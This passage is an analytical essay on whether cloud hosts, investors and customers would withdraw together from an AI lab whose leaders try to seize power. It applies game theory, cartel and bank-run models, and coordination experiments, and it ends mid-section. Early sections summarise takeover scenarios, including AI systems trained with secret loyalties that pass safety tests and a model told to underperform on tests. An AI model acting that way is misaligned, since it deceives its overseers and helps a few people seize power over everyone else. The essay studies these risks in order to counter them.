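# Would the partners of a rogue AI lab withdraw together? Collective action among cloud hosts, investors and customers

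## Why partners are expected to stop a rogue AI lab

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Most of them depend on other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing capacity from larger technology companies and pay for it with money from investors and customers. Some people find this dependence reassuring. They argue that if a lab's leaders tried to use its AI to seize power, the companies it depends on would cut it off, and that leaders who foresaw this would never try.

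Here, a *rogue lab* is a frontier AI company whose leaders use its AI systems to seize power illegitimately. Its *partners* are the cloud hosts, investors and customers it depends on, and *withdrawal* is a partner's decision to stop supplying it, funding it or buying from it. The argument that partners would stop a rogue lab holds only if many of them withdraw at about the same time, at a real loss to each, and nobody else replaces them.

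### How a lab's leaders could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to overthrow the government of an established democracy. They mean AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, which was well beyond the systems that existed when they wrote in April 2025. Three conditions would raise the risk. An institution could replace its human staff with AI systems that obey only its leader. Developers could build in *secret loyalties*, so that a system passes its safety tests while working for someone its users don't know about. And a few people could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves.

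A chief executive could combine these by replacing the lab's researchers with obedient AI systems and ordering those systems to train the next generation to be secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation then does the same to its successor. The armed forces buy systems from that line, test them, find nothing and deploy them. Forethought also sketches a route that needs no military customer. A company automates its own research and then most other work, brings in trillions of dollars from customers and investors, and fills many factories with robots that can do almost any job. When officials worried about its monopoly move to split it up, the chief executive has the robots build thousands of tiny drones and sends them to attack leading figures in the government and the armed forces. Until late in that scenario, the company depends on money from customers and investors, who could stop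 paying.

An ordinary coup can fail if enough people refuse to cooperate. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson recalls a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society would not go along with it. He also draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince each unit that the others have already joined. One tactic is to gather the senior officers, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Similarly, a dozen commercial partners that all dislike what a lab is doing may keep serving it because none has seen another stop.

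AI weakens the check that the Ghanaians used. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs many willing people, which limits how extreme the project can be. She expects AI to remove that limit. But although AI can replace a lab's workers, it can't replace the data centre it runs on or the money to pay for it, at least until the lab has an industrial base of its own. So a lab could depend on its partners for longer than it depends on its staff, which is the best reason to take the partners seriously as a check.

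### The deterrence argument

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The lab needs its partners. Without their computing capacity, money or custom, it could not carry the attempt through.
2. The partners would learn of the attempt in time to act.
3. Each partner would want the attempt to fail.
4. Enough partners would withdraw together.
5. The lab could not replace the partners that left.
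6. The lab's leaders foresee all this.

If all six hold, the leaders don't try.

Two published sources make parts of this argument. Forethought hopes that, given a broad enough consensus against seizures of power, "powerful actors can keep each other in check". *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, supplies premise 3, that almost everyone has an interest in preventing such an outcome, including most of today's powerful people, who stand to lose if one small group ends up making the important decisions. The profile adds that people might be able to coordinate and severely disadvantage anyone who defects. This tentative claim is almost the only support for premise 4, and it concerns powerful people in general, whose position differs from that of a cloud company that could lose a large customer.

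Premise 1 has firmer support. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers a lab that wants to move abroad to escape the American government. The lab would lose its American cloud providers and investors, and every international bank that wants to do business in the United States. It would also need an entirely new supply of chips, which Redwood considers prohibitively difficult to arrange. Most of this pressure comes from the law, however. The president could use export controls and asset freezes, and companies that helped the lab move would face legal trouble themselves. A host deciding on its own whether to drop a rogue lab would have no such order to follow. The analysis therefore shows how much labs depend on their partners, but not whether those partners would withdraw without government backing.

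Premise 2, that partners would find out in time, is probably the most doubtful of the six. Forethought says a lab's leaders could hide how capable their internal models are, even by instructing a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests. On AXRP, Davidson replies that plotters can't be sure of staying hidden either, because someone might invent a new testing method five years later, run it on a stored copy of an old model, and discover the secret loyalty. Premise 2 is still worth granting for the sake of argument, since partners who never find out have no decision to make.

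Premise 3 is less secure than it looks. In the conversation with Qureshi, Hadshar expects ambitious organisations to make deals that give others something they want in exchange for letting the plan go ahead. A partner with a good enough deal may stop wanting the attempt to fail. Even a partner who wants it to fail may prefer that someone else take on the burden of stopping it.

Forethought suggests that many people who would seize power are opportunists, who act only if they happen to get an easy chance. Opportunists should be fairly easy to deter. But the partners' withdrawal deters only leaders who expect it, so a leader who is confident that the partners will stay would not be deterred, even if they were certain to leave.

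The premises left to test are that enough partners would withdraw together (premise 4) and that the lab could not replace the ones that left (premise 5).

### Why a shared interest may not be enough

Suppose a restaurant owner is buying up a market square and plans to evict every other trader. The baker, the butcher and the greengrocer all have shops on the square and supply the restaurant. If all three stop delivering, the restaurant closes and their shops are safe. But the restaurant is the best customer each of them has. A baker who stops alone loses that income and quite possibly the shop as well. A baker who keeps delivering while the other two stop may keep the shop and also make sales to the restaurant for as long as they last.

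This is a *collective action problem*. The members of a group share an interest in some result, but each does better by leaving the sacrifice to the others, which is called *free riding*. If all three traders free ride, nobody stops delivering and they all lose their shops.

Now suppose the baker does stop, out of principle. A second baker hears that the restaurant needs bread and takes over the order. This is *backfilling*, which means taking over the business that a withdrawing partner leaves behind. The second baker may not mean the square any harm, or even know about the plan. Backfilling can undo a withdrawal that has already happened, whereas free riding keeps one from getting big enough in the first place. A lab facing angry partners would be looking for replacements from the first day.

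### What each partner could take away

*Hosts* are the companies that rent computing capacity to labs, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. (The industry calls the largest owners of data centres *hyperscalers*.) If a host withdraws, any training or services running on its chips stop unless the lab has capacity elsewhere. Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to OpenAI's models through their own cloud products, so OpenAI would lose those sales too if they withdrew. Hosts can therefore do the most damage of any partner, and do it fastest. But they also have a lot to lose. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the quickest way to profit from AI is through the demand it creates for cloud services. A host that cuts off a major lab gives up some of that demand, perhaps to a competitor.

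An investor can refuse to put in more money and can try to sell its stake, but it can't take back money the lab has already spent. Withdrawal by investors therefore takes time to have an effect, and it hurts most when the lab needs to raise money again soon. Investors can also put pressure on the people who run the company, as they did in 2023 after OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's main investor, joined venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff in campaigning for his return, and he was back in the job five days later, as TIME recounts. This is good evidence that partners can act together within days. But they were acting to support a leader, and many of them held equity whose value was at stake. Partners might support the leader of a rogue lab in the same way.

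Customers are the people, companies and government agencies that pay to use a lab's models. When they cancel, they reduce the revenue that pays the hosts. Most of them are tiny next to the lab, so each can free ride by assuming that its own cancellation will make no difference. They also need another supplier to switch to. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which the chief executive of an AI company takes over. It assumes that one company has a commanding lead, because close rivals would make it harder for a single group to act against government and civil society. That lead would also make the company's products the hardest to give up, so customers might be least willing to leave when it mattered most.

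One firm can be more than one kind of partner. Microsoft hosts OpenAI, resells its models and owns part of it. If Microsoft withdrew, it would harm OpenAI more than a company with only one of those ties could, and it would also lose more itself.

### Who owns the machines

Premise 5 depends heavily on how much computing capacity exists outside the companies that withdraw. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from five manufacturers, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and misses some owners. Meta uses its chips mainly for its own business. Without its share, roughly a tenth of the world total, the four main hosts have about 60 percent.

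The labs themselves use much less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), whose figures are more tentative, estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the capacity in operation at the end of 2025, that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent, and that those two with Elon Musk's xAI used 20 to 30 percent. The five best-equipped developers, including the labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half.

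This concentration supports premise 4, because only a handful of hosts would have to agree, but it weakens premise 5, because each host is big enough to undermine the others' withdrawal. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, of which perhaps 4 million were running, and says about half of its AI capacity goes to its cloud business. That would give the cloud business about 2 million running H100 equivalents, more than the roughly 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates for all of OpenAI, so a single host that refused to withdraw could in theory house an entire lab of that size.

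In practice it would have to turn away most of its other cloud customers to do so. Capacity was already short in the spring of 2026, when rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. Software tuned for one make of chip can also need a lot of work before it runs well on another. Replacing everything overnight therefore looks implausible, though replacing enough to keep the most important models running looks much more feasible. Commercial rivalry would not necessarily prevent this. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor.

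The balance may shift as the labs grow. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI imagines two labs that together start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and keep outpacing its growth by the same margin. They would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. If the other hosts dropped labs of that size, no remaining host could absorb them. But by then the hosts would earn much of their income from those labs, so dropping them would cost far more than it does now.

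No leader of a frontier AI lab is known to have tried to seize power, so there is no direct evidence of whether partners would withdraw. The indirect evidence comes from formal models, laboratory experiments, the records of sanctions, cartels and boycotts, the AI labs' contracts, and cases in which technology companies withdrew service from a customer.

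## Models of the choice to withdraw or stay

The traders on the market square could all see that stopping deliveries together would save their shops, but each still had a reason to keep delivering. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out when a group like this will fail to act together. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. In an *assurance game*, each player prefers to cooperate provided enough others do. A rogue lab's partners in an assurance game need only be confident that enough of the others will withdraw, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by staying unless something changed what they stood to gain or lose.

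### Four hosts and one lab

Suppose four hosts serve a rogue lab and each earns 10 from it. When a host leaves, the lab offers its business to the others, so a host that stays gains 8 more for every rival that leaves. The lab's attempt to seize power succeeds with probability 0.6 if any host stays and 0.1 if none does. If it succeeds, each host loses L, whether it stayed or left. L might represent expropriation, or the loss of the courts and contracts that the rest of the host's business relies on. All these numbers are invented to show how such factors affect a host's choice to withdraw or stay.

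One host's payoffs then look like this:

| Rivals that leave | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving | Advantage of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 − 0.6L | −0.6L | 10 |
| 1 | 18 − 0.6L | −0.6L | 18 |
| 2 | 26 − 0.6L | −0.6L | 26 |
| 3 | 34 − 0.6L | −0.1L | 34 − 0.5L |

As long as at least one rival stays, a host that leaves gives up its income and the chance of a seizure remains 0.6. A host that sees the other three leave can cut that chance by 0.5 by leaving too. This is worth 0.5L to the host, but it gives up 34 (its own 10 plus 24 from the three rivals). It leaves if 0.5L is more than 34, so L has to be above 68.

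Leaving becomes worthwhile for the hosts as a group at a much lower L than for a host deciding alone. Each host gets 10 − 0.6L if all four stay and −0.1L if all four leave, so leaving together is better when 0.5L is more than 10, or L is above 20.

When L is below 20, the hosts would rather all stay than all leave, so they have no collective action problem among themselves, though their staying may be terrible for everybody else. When L is between 20 and 68, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When L is 40, for example, each host gets −14 if all stay and −4 if all leave, but a host that stays while the others leave gets 10, so nobody leaves.

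When L is above 68, the game becomes an assurance game, where it is stable for all four hosts to leave and also for all four to stay. With L = 100, a host that sees the other three leave gets −10 by following them and −26 by staying, so it follows. If the other three stay, it gets −50 by staying and −60 by leaving alone, so it stays, even though each host would be better off if all four left.

The threshold of L = 68 is a little under seven times what each host earns from the lab. A host that expects to lose the whole company in a seizure exceeds this threshold if the lab accounts for less than about a seventh of the company's value. A diversified host would probably exceed it, but one that had built much of its business around a single lab might not. The host also has to believe the probabilities. If it thinks its departure would lower the chance of a seizure only from 0.6 to 0.5, the threshold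 rises from 68 to 340.

The middle case exists only because of backfilling. Without it, the last host earns 10 from staying, the same as every other host, and leaves once L is above 20. The hosts as a group also prefer to leave once L is above 20, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears and only the assurance game remains. More generally, if a host gains an amount b for every rival that leaves, the dilemma covers every L from 20 to 20 + 6b.

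The last host is therefore a *pivotal partner*, whose own decision determines whether the lab can continue, but it also has the most to gain from staying. The other hosts' departures made its decision pivotal and also increased what it would give up by leaving.

Deciding in sequence can help the hosts withdraw together. Suppose L is 100 for all four hosts, and they decide one after another, publicly and irrevocably. The fourth host will leave if the first three have left. The third host knows this, so if the first two have left, it expects to end up with −10 if it leaves and −34 if it stays, and it leaves. The same reasoning applies to the second host and then to the first, which leaves because it expects the rest to follow. If L is 40 instead, the fourth host would stay, so the third has no reason to leave, and neither do the first two.

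Under this kind of leadership, the earlier a host decides, the lower the L it needs to leave. A host that stays keeps the later ones from leaving, so it takes over business only from those that left before it. The first host therefore needs an L above 20 to leave, the second above 36, the third above 52 and the fourth above 68. This means a host with less to fear can prevent the withdrawal unless it is asked to decide early. Suppose one of the four has an L of 50, perhaps because it expects decent treatment from the new regime, while the others are still at 100. If it decides first or second, it leaves and the rest follow. If it decides third or fourth, it would stay, and because the hosts before it can work this out, nobody leaves.

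These results assume that one remaining host is as good to the lab as four. The computing figures make this conceivable for a lab of OpenAI's present size, but only if the host takes capacity from its other customers. If each departure instead lowers the chance of success by 0.125, four departures still take it from 0.6 to 0.1. A host then leaves on its own if 0.125L is more than 10, that is, if L is above 80. Backfilling makes staying more valuable after each departure, so L has to be above 144 for a second host to leave, 208 for a third and 272 for a fourth. At L = 150 two hosts leave and two stay, and none of them wants to switch. Partial withdrawal, which is never stable in the original game, becomes the normal outcome. How much it helps for half the hosts to leave depends on how many machines the lab needs.

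The model also simplifies by giving each remaining host a gain of 8 for every departure. That is too generous when two or three hosts remain, because they would have to share the business that the others gave up. This doesn't affect the 20 and the 68, which come from comparing all four hosts staying with all four leaving, and from what the last host earns alone.

### If the hosts expect to meet again

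The game above is played only once. Real hosts compete for years, sell to the same customers and often buy from each other, so if one host breaks a joint withdrawal, the others might punish it later.

Economists have studied this mechanism mostly in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high although each could profit by undercutting the rest. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year while everyone cooperates. If it cheats, it earns 18 that year, but the others then stop cooperating and it earns 4 every year after. Let d be the *discount factor*, the value today of one unit of profit next year. A patient firm has a d close to 1.

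Cooperating for ever is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 18 + 4d/(1 − d). Cooperation pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives the usual condition:

d ≥ (cheating profit − cooperative profit) / (cheating profit − punishment profit)

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 8/14, or 0.57. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 is well above this threshold. The number of firms also matters, because the more there are, the larger the share of the market that one can take from the rest by cheating. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, puts the number of competitors first among the factors relevant to collusion. Four hosts are few, which favours a joint withdrawal.

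The threat of punishment is weaker when firms cooperate against a seizure of power, though, because the seizure may prevent the future in which cheats would be punished. Suppose that each year there is a 40 percent chance that the seizure ends normal competition. Next year's profits then have only a 60 percent chance of arriving, so the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.54. This is below the required 0.57, so cooperation fails. If the cheat could earn 34, like the last host in the game above, the required factor would be 0.8, and an annual risk of just over 11 percent would break the agreement.

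This result depends heavily on the risk recurring every year. If the hosts face the 40 percent risk only once, and competition continues as before when the seizure fails, cheating gains 8 now and costs 6 every year after that, with a 60 percent chance that those later years happen. The expected discounted loss is 0.6 × 54, or about 32, far more than the gain of 8. A single risk would have to be above 85 percent before cooperation failed. Fear of retaliation therefore sustains cooperation much better when a lab's leaders make one desperate gamble than during a long slide in which each year might be the last normal one.

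The calculation also assumes that a successful lab would treat loyal and disloyal hosts alike, so that payoffs after a seizure cancel out of the comparison between staying and leaving. But the lab might well reward the hosts that stayed. Suppose that in the four-host game it gives each of them a reward of 20. A host that stays receives the reward 60 percent of the time, which is worth 12, so the last host now compares 0.5L with 46 instead of 34. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma for L between 44 and 92. If the lab spares loyal hosts all of the loss, no L is large enough to make any host leave, and the hosts no longer share an interest in leaving. In that case, premise 3 of the deterrence argument, that each partner would want the attempt to fail, no longer holds either.

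Such a promise would be hard to enforce in court against a group that has just overthrown a government. A penalty for hosts that stayed, payable if the seizure fails, depends on the government surviving and following through, but it could still be powerful. If the seizure has a 40 percent chance of failure, a penalty above 25 would make a host leave even if all three rivals stayed. For any L above 20, a penalty above 65 would make leaving every host's best choice whatever the others did.

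### Agreeing on the terms

Even patient hosts would have to agree on terms, such as who stops first, whether the others compensate the host with the biggest contract, and whether a host that drops the lab's training runs may keep selling the lab's models. Several arrangements might be better for everyone than no withdrawal, but each host would prefer a different one.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, builds this quarrel into a model of two states. First they bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either can cheat on the deal, and the other takes some time to notice and respond. In the version that Fearon analyses, one observed violation ends cooperation for good. The deal holds if, for each state,

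rD ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

where r is the discount rate (low for a patient state), D is the time it takes to detect and answer a violation, a is what a cheat earns per unit of time, c is the cost of having no cooperation, and z is what the state gets from the deal. Patience and fast detection therefore help, and lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the state with the small z is more tempted to cheat. For hosts, D would be the time it takes to discover that a competitor is still supplying the lab, perhaps through a reseller with an unfamiliar name.

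Those results are familiar from the study of cartels, but the bargaining stage adds a more surprising one, that patience can delay agreement. Each state holds out in the hope that the other will give in first, and a more patient state has more reason to hold out because it gives more weight to the lasting gains from a better deal, relative to the losses from delay. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 1 a year and the worse one 0, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and both discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the model's slowest equilibrium, the states have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average delay is one year. Halving the discount rate doubles the average delay to two years and lowers the chance of a deal within the first year to about 39 percent. As the discount rate approaches zero, the average delay grows without limit.

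So when the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach. An agreement that took a year to reach would be useless against a coup. In Fearon's model, however, states settle sooner if the gains from cooperating are available only for a limited time, so the hosts might agree faster in an emergency. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, negotiators made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. But a shorter future also leaves less time to punish cheats, so an agreement that the hosts sign quickly in a crisis might do little to bind them.

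How much of this applies to the hosts depends on how freely they can compromise, because the model allows only two deals. If parties can propose any split and know each other's position exactly, standard theory predicts immediate agreement. If they are unsure of each other's position, long standoffs are possible again, but not inevitable. Fearon also points out that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect no deal to be enforceable, and may sign something vague for political purposes. On this view, a joint statement from the hosts that set out principles but not who would stop what and when would be a bad sign.

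### Why investors and customers may run

Backfilling makes each departure good for the hosts that remain, but departures usually hurt the remaining investors. When some investors leave, the lab becomes more likely to fail, and those who stayed would lose their money if it did. Customers who build products on the lab's models face a similar risk because they need the lab to stay in business. Withdrawal can then become a *run*, in which each departure leads to more departures by making it riskier to stay.

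The classic account, *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983), models a bank that invests deposits in projects that pay well only if they run to completion. Some depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so the bank promises to pay on demand.

Suppose 100 depositors each put 1 dollar in a bank. The bank's projects return 1.50 for every dollar held to the end but only 1.00 for every dollar cashed in early, and the bank promises 1.10 to anyone who withdraws early. If 20 depositors withdraw, the bank cashes in 22 dollars' worth of projects. The other 78 dollars grow to 117, and the 80 who waited get about 1.46 each, more than the 1.10 they would have got by withdrawing. If 80 withdraw, only 12 dollars remain, which grow to 18, and the 20 who waited get 90 cents each, less than they would have got by withdrawing. Withdrawing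 becomes the better choice at about 73 withdrawals. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying 90 of them.

In one equilibrium only the depositors who need cash withdraw, and in another everyone rushes to withdraw. The bank is sound in both, but it is vulnerable to a run because it has promised more on demand than its projects would fetch today and pays depositors in order of arrival until it has nothing left.

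In the model, anything that makes depositors expect a run can start one, even sunspots. But real runs tend to follow events that cast doubt on the value of a bank's assets, according to *Bank Runs and Panics*, a primer on the Money and Banking website. The primer mentions research that traces the American panic of 1907 to a squeeze on credit after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. Credible evidence that a lab's leaders were planning a coup would presumably count as such an event.

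Diamond and Dybvig extend the argument from banks to any firm that funds slow, illiquid projects with very short-term debt. A lender who expects the others not to renew their loans may also refuse, even when the firm would be fine if they all renewed. An AI lab fits this description to the extent that its money comes from loans that fall due soon, funding rounds that are still open, and contracts that customers can cancel. It has spent much of that money on training and equipment, which it could not turn into cash at full value. The argument fits shareholders poorly, because selling a share only changes who owns it.

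A run could check a rogue lab even if its partners don't care about democracy and wouldn't suffer from the seizure, because they only need to fear being the last to leave. But someone with enough money can easily stop a run. Diamond and Dybvig show that deposit insurance removes the reason to run, and that in the simplest version of their model the insurer never has to pay, because nobody runs once the guarantee is credible. They think a government is best placed to give that guarantee, since a private insurer needs reserves to be credible. A rich host or investor that guaranteed the lab's debts might have those reserves. It could then halt a run by dozens of others at little cost, which would be cheaper than replacing their money.

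A bank can also protect itself by limiting withdrawals. In the example, it could announce that it will stop paying out after 50 withdrawals. Depositors who wait are then sure to do better than those who withdraw, so only those who need the cash withdraw. Long contracts and cancellation fees could protect a lab in a similar way.

The theory so far allows two outcomes and gives no way to tell which will occur. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, show how a little uncertainty can determine the outcome. In their simplest example, which comes from earlier work by Carlsson and van Damme, two people each decide whether to invest. Not investing pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other person also invests and θ − 1 if not. If both know θ exactly, each invests when θ is above 1 and declines when it is below 0, regardless of what the other does. When θ is between 0 and 1, it is stable for both to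 invest or for neither to, and which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

Now suppose each person sees only a slightly noisy private estimate of θ. Someone whose estimate is below 0 stays out. Someone whose estimate is just above 0 knows that the other person's estimate is about equally likely to be lower or higher, so there is a large chance of investing alone, and staying out is again better. The same reasoning then applies to people with slightly higher estimates, and it can be repeated for all estimates up to ½. A similar argument for investing starts at 1 and works down to ½. The only remaining strategy is to invest if your estimate is above ½ and stay out otherwise.

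The result also holds for large numbers of players. Each player can assume that the proportion of others who invest is equally likely to take any value, and choose the best response to that. Applied to a lab's funders, the model predicts that they will all desert a lab with a θ between 0 and ½, although they would make money if they all stayed. If the lab were rogue, their desertion would be welcome.

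Joint withdrawal is less likely among hosts. Suppose each host has an imprecise estimate of L, the cost of a seizure, and thinks it equally likely that zero, one, two or three of its rivals will leave. Staying earns 22 on average. Leaving matters only if all three rivals have left, which is one case in four, so it is worth a quarter of 0.5L. A host therefore leaves only if L is above 176. That is far higher than the 68 at which leaving together becomes stable or the 20 at which it becomes worthwhile. Without backfilling, the threshold would be 80.

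The figure of 176 is less well supported than the ½. For their main result Morris and Shin assume that a player's incentive to act never falls as more of the others act. Backfilling breaks this assumption, because the incentive to leave falls with each of the first two departures and jumps only at the third. A weaker theorem still applies if the errors in the hosts' estimates are well behaved. Under that theorem there is one equilibrium in which hosts leave when their estimates are above a fixed cut-off, but other kinds of equilibrium are not ruled out.

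Their analysis also explains why it matters how news arrives. When news is public, such as a leaked memo on every front page, people learn the facts and also learn that everyone else has heard them. Separate private warnings to four hosts could contain the same facts and have much less effect, because none of the four would know what the others had been told.

### How a lab could split its partners

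So far the lab has only handed out the business of departing hosts, but its leaders would surely do more. They could make a *divide-and-conquer offer*, a special deal to keep some partners so that the others' withdrawal fails.

The theory of such offers grew out of a debate over whether a monopolist can keep a competitor out by getting customers to sign contracts that forbid them to buy from anyone else. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) showed that this can sometimes be profitable, despite a long-standing objection that customers lose more from monopoly prices than the monopolist gains, and so would demand more for their signatures than those signatures are worth. Suppose there are 100 customers and a new competitor needs at least 15 of them to cover its costs, so the monopolist has to sign up only 86. A customer who expects 86 others to sign loses nothing by signing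 too, since the competitor will stay away regardless, and so may sign for next to nothing. If everyone expects everyone else to refuse, nobody signs. Both outcomes are stable unless the monopolist can afford to pay 86 customers their full loss. If it can, customers all know that refusing won't bring the competitor in, so the monopolist doesn't have to pay them.

Approaching customers one at a time can be cheaper still. In another of their examples, the monopolist needs 90 signatures out of 100, earns 10 from each customer if it succeeds, and would have to pay 14 to compensate a customer in full. Buying 90 signatures at that price would cost 1,260, more than the total profit of 1,000. But once the monopolist has already spent 980 on the first 70 signatures, it would be worth paying for the last 20. The remaining customers can see this, so they sign without being paid.

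The hosts of a rogue lab can be split in much the same way, and more easily, because the lab needs only one. In the assurance game with L = 100, all four hosts would leave if they trusted each other. Now suppose the lab promises to pay 17 to any host that is the only one left. That host would get −9 by staying and −10 by leaving, so it would stay. Staying is then the best choice for every host in every row of the table. All four stay, each ends up with −50 instead of −10, and the lab never pays the 17. The hosts would be better off if they could commit in advance to refusing the money.

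If the lab wants a signed promise from one host instead, the price depends on what that host expects. A host that believes the withdrawal would otherwise succeed should ask for at least 40, the difference between −10 and −50. A host that believes the withdrawal would fail anyway might sign for almost nothing. In either case, once it signs, the other three have no reason to leave and get no compensation.

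In the monopoly case, exclusion depends only partly on customers failing to talk to each other. *Exclusive Contracts and Demand Foreclosure* (Spector, 2007) summarises later work by Segal and Whinston that separates two mechanisms. The first exploits customers' lack of coordination and is fragile, since customers who can talk may agree to refuse. The second offers good terms to a few customers and nothing to the rest, and it can succeed even when they talk, because the favoured few are content. In the original model, a monopolist that has to make everyone the same offer can't exclude a competitor if the customers can coordinate. A rogue lab could make different offers to different partners unless a law or a contract prevented it.

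Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) list the conditions for this kind of exclusion in *Naked Exclusion*, a short reply to Segal and Whinston with the same main title as their own original article. The competitor must need a minimum scale, and the victims must expect the tactic to succeed and be unable to coordinate against it. They add that the three most relevant United States Supreme Court decisions don't fit these conditions, so those cases can't show whether this kind of exclusion ever happens. This is a reason to be careful about applying the theory to AI labs.

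Fumagalli and Motta show that the result holds only when the customers compete weakly with each other. If they compete fiercely, one that stays free to buy from the new competitor can take sales from those that signed. Its orders alone may be enough to bring the competitor in, so nobody signs. Hosts also compete fiercely, but in the four-host game, a host that turns down the special deal loses business to its rivals instead of winning it from them. Competition would help the withdrawal only if refusing to serve the lab won a host enough other customers to make up for that loss.

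Better contracts are more promising. Spector proves that inefficient exclusion of a new competitor becomes impossible if contracts can include both penalties for breach and offers that depend on what others do. A similar contract would help the hosts. Suppose L = 40, in the middle of the prisoner's dilemma range, and the four hosts are offered an agreement to drop the lab. It takes effect only if all four sign, and any host that then stays pays a penalty of 27. Before the penalty, staying is worth at most 26 more than leaving (when two rivals have left), so every host leaves whatever it expects the others to do. Each host also wants to sign, because a single refusal cancels the agreement and leaves all of them with −14 instead of −4.

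The lab could offer to cover the penalty, so the hosts would have to set it higher than the lab could pay. They would also need to write the agreement before a crisis, find a court that would still enforce it during one, and comply with antitrust law, which may treat a joint refusal to deal as an illegal *group boycott*.

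## Laboratory experiments on boycotts, runs and divided buyers

In the four-host game with L at 100, all four hosts leaving and all four staying are both stable outcomes. Game theory doesn't settle which will happen, so economists have observed people playing similar games for money. The players are usually students and the sums are small, but the experimenter sets what each choice is worth, whereas nobody knows exactly what a cloud company would lose by dropping a lab.

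### When one holdout spoils the result

*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the best-known of these experiments, which Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published in 1990. Each student chose an effort level from 1 to 7. The lowest choice in the group set the reward for everyone, and each unit of effort cost the student who made it 10 cents. Each student earned $1.30 in a round if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. This was an assurance game, because nobody could gain by choosing a lower number than the rest. The only reason to choose a low number was fear that somebody else would.

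In large groups, that fear was enough to undermine cooperation. Students in groups of 14 to 16, who couldn't communicate, began with widely scattered choices, but within ten rounds 72 percent had dropped to 1. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, which made 7 a safe choice, and by the fifth round 96 percent of the students were choosing it. When the cost was restored, 84 percent fell to 1 within five rounds, although they had just seen almost everyone cooperate.

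Pairs did far better when the partners stayed together, and 90 percent of those students reached 7 within seven rounds. When students changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. Small group size therefore helped most when the members had a history with each other, as the main hosts do.

Groups as small as the set of main hosts can collapse too. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of such experiments, lists replications with the same payoffs in which groups of 6 to 14 collapsed. It also lists replications with similar payoffs and the same result, including some by Brandts and Cooper with groups of four. In another experiment it covers, students played in groups of five or seven, and the reward depended on either the second-lowest or the fourth-lowest choice. In the first round, they responded more to this rule than to group size. If one remaining host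 can sustain the lab, the partners face the harshest rule, because a single holdout can defeat them. If the lab needs three of the four hosts, any two can stop it by withdrawing, and partners might be bolder from the start.

Van Huyck and colleagues also tried a version with groups of nine in which the reward depended on the median choice. With a few minor exceptions, these groups converged on the first round's median rather than falling to the lowest choice or rising to the highest. So if a withdrawal needed only a majority of partners to succeed, the first few decisions could matter a great deal.

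Large groups can coordinate if they start small. Lecture slides from UC San Diego summarise an experiment by Roberto Weber in which groups grew from 2 students to 12 over 22 rounds. Growing slowly helped, but only when newcomers knew what the group had done before they joined. Even then, the success tended to erode, because students in some groups expected the minimum to fall by one each time someone was added. Partners might organise a withdrawal the same way, starting with two hosts that trust each other and adding the rest in public view.

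### Promises to leave

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failures are probably the exception, in and outside the laboratory, because so many simple changes prevent them. Communication is among the most effective. In one game they describe, each of two players chooses between a safe option worth 800 and a risky one worth 1,000 if both choose it and nothing otherwise. Without communication, players often failed to reach the better outcome. One-way messages reduced the problem, and two-way messages eliminated it.

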